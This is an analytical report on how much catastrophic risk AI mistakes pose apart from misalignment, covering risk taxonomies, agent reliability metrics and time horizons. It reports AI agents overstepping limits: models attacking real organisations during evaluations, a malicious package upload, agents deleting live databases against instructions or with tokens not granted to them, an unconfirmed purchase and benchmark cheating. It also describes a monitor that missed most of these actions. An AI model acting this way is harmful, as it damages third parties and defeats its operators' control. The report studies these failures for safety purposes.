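# How much catastrophic risk comes from AI mistakes, without misalignment or misuse

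## What counts as an AI mistake, and the argument that mistakes are a small risk

In AI safety, a mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its output would lead to it. In 2024, for example, Google's AI search summaries recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza because the software treated a joke as advice. Most such errors are small, and people notice and correct them. Research on catastrophic AI risk has mostly not examined whether one could grow into a catastrophe when nobody means harm and the system pursues no goal of its own. It deals mainly with people who use AI as a weapon and with AI systems that come to act against their developers.

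In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, gave reasons for giving little attention to the risk of catastrophe from AI mistakes, in a few paragraphs of a very long paper. They compared AI error with human error, and the strength of their argument depends a good deal on how one defines a mistake and a catastrophe.

### Four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the harms that advanced AI might cause by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might use it to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by confidently giving answers it knows are wrong and that human checkers fail to catch.

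In a mistake, the AI system produces a short run of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they will. The paper's example is an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) running a power grid. Unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, the agent overloads the line and burns it out, and the power fails. Structural risk, the remaining area, is harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no single one of them could have prevented by changing its own behaviour.

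Shah and colleagues warn that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. Small changes to the power-line example would move it from one area to another. If the agent had the maintenance record but ignored it because its training had rewarded uninterrupted supply, the power cut would be misalignment. One might call it structural if every grid company had cut back on inspections because its rivals did.

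Shah and colleagues use the word "know" very broadly. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies inside the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to predict it. They call such reasons intrinsic, and reasons that lie in the system's surroundings extrinsic. For example, an assistant might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, without having been told that the user is at a funeral. Only harm from extrinsic reasons counts as a mistake. On this reading, a loan-scoring model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles an intention.

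Read strictly, the definition counts few cases as mistakes. It also doesn't fit the paper's own examples well. Shah and colleagues count the pizza glue as a mistake, yet a failure to recognise sarcasm is surely a fact about the system. They also write that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, and a lack of capability is also intrinsic to the system. A plainer sense of the word is more useful for estimating risk. From here on, "mistake" includes errors of skill as well as errors of missing information, as long as the system did not foresee the harm.

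### Accidents, malfunctions and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) used "accident" for unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems. These accidents included systems exploiting flaws in their reward, which Shah and colleagues now treat as one of the two sources of misalignment. Readers should therefore not treat an estimate of "accident risk" from before about 2020 as an estimate of the risk from mistakes. DeepMind's blog post about Shah and colleagues' paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), still lists "accidents" where the paper lists "mistakes".

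By 2019 many writers divided AI risk into only accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both words direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a user's malice. They gave the example of the European railways in 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all, which helped bring on the war even though the trains ran as intended. Dafoe later co-authored the DeepMind paper, which treats such structural risks as a separate area.

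The dispute was partly about blame. In a discussion under the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, later the DeepMind paper's first author, responded to the worry that the word "accident" excuses negligent people. He noted that the failures of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner were accidents, and people do blame Boeing for them. Similarly, when an AI system causes harm by mistake, the people who deployed it may still have been careless.

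*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, classifies risks differently, dividing them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both "reliability challenges" and loss of control, so a fabricated legal citation and an AI system escaping human control fall into the same category. The reliability failures include false statements, bad reasoning, errors on unfamiliar inputs, misused tools and poor coordination between agents. Most of these would count as mistakes in the plain sense. The report treats misalignment separately, as one factor that makes loss of control more likely.

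### When a false belief is not enough

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents that are hard to classify as either mistakes or misalignment. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations.

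An AI model that attacks a real company while believing the company is part of an exercise seems to have made a mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account of three such cases, judged them closer to operational failures because the models appeared to hold that belief. By September, Anthropic had come to describe the behaviour as misaligned, and regretted relying on Claude's own statements to infer what it believed.

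The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security vendor's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of the same model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies read 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, so the model was able to interpret the evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly recognized the system as real at about 1% of its steps.

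The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points and changed what the model saw. When they added signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to the malicious upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, as often as before. Only a direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

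The false belief therefore did not settle whether the action was a mistake. A wrong belief explains an action only if a more accurate belief would have changed the action, and Mythos 5 kept acting the same way over a wide range of evidence, even as its stated belief changed. The belief also came partly from the fault it was supposed to excuse. Anthropic names two failings: biased reasoning, a habit of reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could do harm. Both are what Shah and colleagues call intrinsic reasons.

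Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. The model correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because its name nearly matched the fictional one and the test network could reach it. When the researchers added a banner that forbade access, the share of replays in which the model accessed the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. In this case, the false belief did influence the model's behaviour. Anthropic still called the conduct reckless, because the question of permission came up in only 1.5% of replays. The behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 looks more like an honest mistake, since the model tried to abandon the exercise eight times and a fault in the test software prevented it.

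This evidence is limited. Anthropic was examining its own product, although it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate. Its tools for reading the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5's statements differed from those states, and it found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone. Ordinary error probably played a part too. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so the models may lean towards "this is a simulation" whenever they are unsure, a habit that worked well until the environment was real. Some researchers use experiments to study the boundary between mistakes and misalignment, splitting a model's errors into a consistent part (bias) and a scattered part (variance). The 2026 cases show that an estimate of the risk from mistakes will have to exclude some of what first looks like honest error.

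### The case for setting mistakes aside

DeepMind's argument starts from the point that a mistake has no adversary behind it. A hacker who meets one defence looks for a way round it, and a misaligned system might do the same. But when an AI wrongly estimates a power line's condition, nobody is steering the error towards a gap in the safeguards, so engineers who test patiently have a good chance of finding the error and removing its cause.

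Shah and colleagues infer from this that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk, and that it should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They add that such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They conclude that severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and that good practice can reduce the risk further. They don't quantify this judgement, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper because of it.

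A supporting argument is that defences that hold against deliberate attacks, in places that already expect them, should also hold against mistakes. This seems right for mistakes that come from outside. It is less convincing for an agent that has its own passwords and permissions, because it works behind the defences, where its actions look like those of a trusted employee.

The argument that mistakes are a small risk rests mainly on the comparison with human error, which Shah and colleagues say holds only if people keep applying the precautions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a case in which people did not. In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake under commercial pressure. They feared that an oversensitive system would compare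 badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the project.

Even where people apply the precautions in full, it is doubtful that they work as well for AI as for human error. Bengio and colleagues list several ways AI failures differ from those of human professionals: they are novel, they can happen on a large scale, it is hard to predict when they will occur, and users readily trust a confident answer. Much of the engineering that protects people from human error relies on humans failing at different times, and slowly enough for a colleague to notice. AI agents leave people fewer chances to step in, and agents that run on the same underlying model may fail together, though Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of this yet in deployed systems. They conclude that no combination of existing methods makes AI reliable enough for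 critical domains.

Shah and colleagues qualify the claim about history by noting that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. Very few people have ever held a position in which one error could kill a million others. The lack of such disasters might therefore show that safety engineering is excellent, or only that there were few opportunities for them. These explanations have opposite implications for how risky it is to let AI systems take over more decisions. The historical record also includes errors of state planning that led to famines with millions of dead.

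Shah and colleagues name two settings where they find severe harm from mistakes most plausible. One is research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, whose risks an AI might have missed if scientists had not already warned about them. The other is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition could push armed forces to deploy systems they do not fully trust. These are large exceptions, because they include many of the settings where we would expect a catastrophe to start.

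### How bad is a catastrophe?

Shah and colleagues describe severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but don't specify how large that harm must be. Here, a catastrophe means about a million deaths or more, or comparable lasting damage to civilisation. Almost every software failure on record falls far short of this, but these failures are evidence about how errors start, spread and stop.

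California lawmakers have set the threshold much lower than a million deaths. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The law is also narrower in kind. According to the provisions set out in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's guide, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

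- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include plain error. If the grid agent in DeepMind's hypothetical example burnt out its power line and 60 hospital patients died as a result, the death toll would exceed California's threshold, but the incident would probably not fit any of the three descriptions.

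### A formula for keeping count

The disagreement over DeepMind's argument becomes easier to follow with some simple bookkeeping. The formula is this report's own:

Expected catastrophes a year = N × p × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

N is the number of potentially catastrophic decisions that people delegate to AI systems each year. The error rate p is the chance that such a decision goes wrong in the dangerous way. d is the chance that somebody or something catches the error in time, and r is the chance of halting or reversing the effects of an uncaught error.

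Shah and colleagues propose four ways to reduce the risk from mistakes, each acting on a different part of the formula. Making AI systems more capable lowers p, but even a capable system can't use information it never receives. Hospital staff, for example, pass on much of what matters by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records will miss it. People also give more capable systems more work, so N may rise as p falls. Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes situations lowers N directly. For example, the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A shield, a separate system that verifies each action before it takes effect, raises d. Engineers used one to keep an AI-run cooling system for data centres within safe limits. In staged deployment, developers expose a system to higher stakes only as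 they find and fix its faults, as self-driving car developers do, so that p is already low by the time N is large.

As an invented example of how the terms combine, suppose N is 10,000, p is 0.001, and d and r are both 0.99. There would then be ten dangerous errors a year. One in a hundred would escape detection, and one in a hundred of those would also escape reversal, which gives 0.001 expected catastrophes a year, or one in a thousand years. Numbers like these would support DeepMind's argument.

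The multiplication is only valid, though, if r is the reversal rate for errors that detection has missed, which are not typical errors. If whatever defeats detection also defeats reversal, r is zero for those errors, the last factor becomes 1, and the result is 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one a decade. If reversal still works for half of them, the result is 0.05 a year. The risk is then a hundred or fifty times higher, although the error rate and the quality of each safeguard, measured separately, have not changed.

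In practice, safeguards can share a weakness in this way. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the event, would have flagged Mythos 5's actions. It flagged only about 1% of them, because the monitor, like the model, accepted the written reasoning about a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

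## How reliable AI agents are, and how much they are trusted to do

The error rate p in the formula depends on how reliable AI agents are, and the number of delegated decisions N depends on how much people trust them. Researchers have measured agents' errors in some detail, though mostly on tasks where failure does no harm. There is much less evidence on N.

The pattern of an agent's errors matters as well as their number. A second attempt will often expose a random error, but if the agent makes the same error every time, repeating the task only seems to confirm the wrong answer.

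### Scattered and consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, working mainly in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, measured how much of AI models' error is random. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times, and split the error with a standard identity from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right setting for a valve is 100. A system that answers 104 every time has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A system that alternates between 96 and 104 has no bias, since its answers average 100, but it has a variance of 16. Both have a total error of 16. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the system that always answers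 104 and 1 for the system that alternates.

Most of the study's questions do not have numerical answers, so the researchers adapted the formula that splits error into bias and variance. For multiple-choice questions, bias measures how far the model's average probabilities are from the correct answer, and variance measures how far single responses are from that average. For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempted repair passed.

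The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, which share a design but differ in size. They answered science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They also fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench). In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

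The clearest result was that, in every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions also take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each programming task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more scattered.

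Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the imitation experiment, increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance, so the larger models had learned the goal better than they had learned to reach it reliably.

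The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent in most cases, but this effect was small compared with the natural variation between short and long attempts.

### Will failures look like industrial accidents?

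Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They offer two reasons but tested neither. One is that a language model produces a sequence of steps, and nothing in its basic design makes the sequence converge on a goal. Developers have to train the model to do this, which may get harder as the range of possible actions grows. The other is that random deviations add up over a long sequence unless something corrects them. Averaging many attempts would correct them, but an agent acting in the world often can't start over.

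Critics in online discussions of the paper objected that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever fail, but its errors would count as almost perfectly "incoherent". A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Randomness can also be deliberate, as when a good poker player varies their play so that opponents can't predict it. After the criticism, the researchers revised the blog post to stress that their measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number.

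A more serious objection is that we can learn little from the results about far more capable systems. The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they used. The smallest models were biased because they lacked skill, so their behavior doesn't show what a highly skilled system with a wrong goal would do. One of the researchers replied that trends across model sizes have often held for much larger models, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. This reply is somewhat convincing for the effect of length, which appeared in every setting, but much less so for the effect of size, which changed direction depending on task difficulty.

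Another critic pointed out that "incoherence" lumps together several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up a fact that one search would have found, or have all the facts but weigh its principles wrongly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help with a lost instruction, and a prompt to check would help with a missing fact, but neither would correct how the agent weighs its principles. Nobody has yet sorted the study's failures this way, so we do not know how many were ordinary mistakes.

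Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the mark of misalignment, but splitting error into bias and variance cannot separate mistakes from misalignment. An agent with an outdated map of a power grid may overload the same line every time it runs. All of its error is then bias, although the cause is the outdated map rather than a wrong goal. A model that deceives its users in only some runs is misaligned, yet it would show considerable variance.

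The split between scattered and consistent errors is still useful for judging safeguards. Asking an agent the same question ten times, or having a second copy check the first, catches scattered errors but misses consistent ones, including those that several models share. These checks also work only before the agent acts, because they can't restore a database it has already deleted.

### Time horizons

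METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs an AI agent on the same task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

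METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is not how long an agent can work unattended, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also covers a narrow kind of work. The tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can score. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't yet know the project.

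*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every 207 days. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same pace but was four to six times shorter, so a model that sometimes managed a difficult task could not be relied on for a moderately difficult one.

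The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons was wider for at least one model in 2026. METR's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. After METR corrected a fault in its curve fitting in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the times humans would need for many of them are guesses.

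By spring, the test was running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least that length, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account. METR now marks any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert's account links this to cheating by the model.

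On November 20, METR published a new version of its tests, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

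A test on ordinary office work supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on its capabilities index. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Success on long software tasks is therefore weak evidence of reliability in work that no program can score, which includes most decisions with catastrophic stakes.

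### From half the time to nearly always

An agent that fails half the time can't be trusted with decisions that matter. For those, we would want to know the length of tasks it can complete 99% or 99.9% of the time. METR does not publish time horizons at these success rates. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

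The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of work a person would need. A long task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so the chance of success shrinks by the same factor with each added minute. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

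S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: half of the attempts survive to length h, a quarter to 2h and an eighth to 3h. Solving for t gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate S:

t = h × log₂(1/S)

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, meaning it succeeds at half of 24-hour tasks. Such an agent would succeed at 80% of tasks of about 7.7 hours, 99% of tasks of about 21 minutes and 99.9% of tasks of about 2 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate shortens the task about tenfold.

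In the 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant risk. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, which has an extra exponent k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the curve is flatter, so agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the human figure was about 0.37. The change matters little near 50% success and a great deal at 99.9%, as the two formulas show for an agent with a 24-hour horizon:

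| Required success rate | Longest task, half-life model (k = 1) | Longest task, Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | under 2 seconds |

Even the Weibull curve may be wrong for short tasks. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

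The February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also fit the half-life model badly. The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was about a fourteenth. METR's method may explain part of the gap. In a METR research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) found that the fitted curve depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. Reasonable alternative assumptions reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the largest adjustments both applied to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be between a fifth and a quarter of its 50% horizon, still below the predicted third.

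The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The half-life model puts our 24-hour agent's 99% horizon at 21 minutes and its 99.9% horizon at 2 minutes, both within this range. Cutting a task from 21 minutes to 2 may therefore improve the agent's reliability much less than the model predicts.

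Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

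### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Ord read the low value of k as a sign that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that had got through the first hours of a long delegated job would be fairly unlikely to fail in the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve is not evidence that the risk per minute falls during a task. Suppose the risk per minute is constant within every task, but some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. The agent fails at most of the hard tasks even when they are short, so making them longer adds few failures. The overall curve then flattens, as it would if the risk were falling. Zhao simulated data with constant risk and varied difficulty, and the Weibull fit gave an exponent of 0.53, close to the value that persuaded Ord.

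There is good evidence that difficulty varies in this way. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly luck on each attempt.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's risk of failure per minute changes during the task, which the curve can't show. If the risk were constant, the task length at which two attempts both succeed half the time would be half the ordinary 50% horizon. A length above half the horizon suggests that the risk rises during the task, and a length below half suggests that it falls. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear signs of a falling risk in any model. For the five most capable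 models in the older of METR's two data sets, the results suggested a rising risk, which would be expected if early errors cause later ones.

The finding depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer data set, it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. Tasks might also get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that long jobs become safer as they proceed. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to find out.

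### Reliability apart from accuracy

Average success leaves out much of what an engineer means by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools;
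- predictability, or whether its stated confidence tells users when it will fail;
- safety, which here means how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA test, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

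Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

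The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. A low score means that the result of one run doesn't reliably predict the result of the next, not that the agent often fails.

The results on predictability are the most relevant to safeguards. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a supervisor find the 20% that failed. Finding the failures this way requires discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some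 of the newest models. Poor discrimination limits d in the formula, because people without time to check everything won't know which work to check.

The most encouraging result was that the newest models broke the rules much less often. Most violations were minor, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues still left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Testing on 26 airline tasks reveals almost nothing about events that happen once in a million decisions.

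The study is also limited because it used a single software set-up for each test, had an AI model judge the rule violations, and predates the models that lead at the end of 2026. Its comparison with other industries is still useful. The US aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 24-hour horizon fails at a rate of about 3% for each hour of human work. To match the aviation target hour for hour, no more than about one in 29 million of its failures could be catastrophic. That may be true of an agent that books flights, but it would need to be shown for one that controls a power grid.

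### Does delegation outpace reliability?

Making AI agents more reliable may not reduce the total harm from their mistakes, because people delegate more to more reliable agents. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions a year with similar stakes and get one in 1,000 dangerously wrong, which is one dangerous error a year. Developers then cut the error rate to one in 10,000, and people respond by delegating 100 times as many of these decisions. The agents now make ten dangerous errors a year. If safeguards catch and reverse the same share of errors as before, expected harm rises tenfold.

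The safeguards may not stay the same either. Suppose a human reviewer used to catch nine errors in ten, and the company drops the review because the agent has become so good. Before the change, the agent made one error a year, and on average 0.1 a year got past the reviewer. Afterwards it makes ten a year and all of them get through, so expected harm is a hundred times higher.

These figures, including the hundredfold growth, are invented. To support the claim that delegation is outpacing reliability, we would need to know how many consequential decisions agents make without approval, and how fast that number is growing. Time horizons and reliability scores provide neither, because they measure how agents perform, not how people use them. The other evidence is indirect. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would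 require handing a lot of work to AI, but it wouldn't show how much of that work people still approve.

The opposing view is that users trust systems only as they prove reliable, so that N grows no faster than p falls. Some evidence supports this. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants while these were still unreliable, because a person reviewed the output before it took effect. In automation, by contrast, the agent's output is the final action. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Epoch AI found that the newest models fell short of its standard for employees, and METR's staff did not find evaluations written by a leading model useful, which suggests that people who can judge the work notice when it is poor.

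Rabanser and colleagues collected incidents in which AI agents failed in use. New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and an assistant from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Both had seemed capable enough in internal assessments. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the confirmation that its user was supposed to give, so agents can make more decisions than people mean to delegate to them. These incidents cannot show how common the problem is or whether it is growing, because nobody has also counted the tasks that went without incident.

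Trusting agents with more only as they earn it also limits risk less than it first appears. If a company gives agents only tasks at which they succeed 80% of the time, it will hand over longer tasks as the agents improve. One task in five will still fail, and each failure will involve more work and more decisions that nobody reviewed. The risk falls only if the company demands a higher success rate as the stakes rise. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a related rule, that an agent acting without a person's review should have to be more reliable than one whose output a person approves first.

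High success rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, one needs to see it make about 30,000 representative decisions in a row without an error. A bank can observe that many refund decisions in a short time, but no one can observe responses to 30,000 nuclear alarms or famines, and a good record with refunds is poor evidence of how an agent would handle them. The reply's assumption that users can wait until a system has earned their trust is therefore plausible for routine work. For rare decisions with the highest stakes, users would have to trust the system before it had a record to justify doing so.

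## AI agents that deleted data by mistake, and what could be restored

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents deleted live databases while doing routine software work. The losses were tiny compared with a catastrophe, but the cases give some evidence about two terms in the formula, the chance that someone catches an error in time (d) and the chance of reversing one that nobody caught (r).

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

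PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

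The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To give Railway the command, the agent needed an API token, a digital key that lets a program act on a customer's account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage.

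The agent then sent a single command, volumeDelete, with the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept its backups in the same place, so the command deleted them too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A wrong guess like this is an ordinary mistake. But the agent also violated written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it used a token that nobody had given it for this task. This looks more like the recklessness Anthropic later found in its own models. Crane called the explanation a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it after learning the result.

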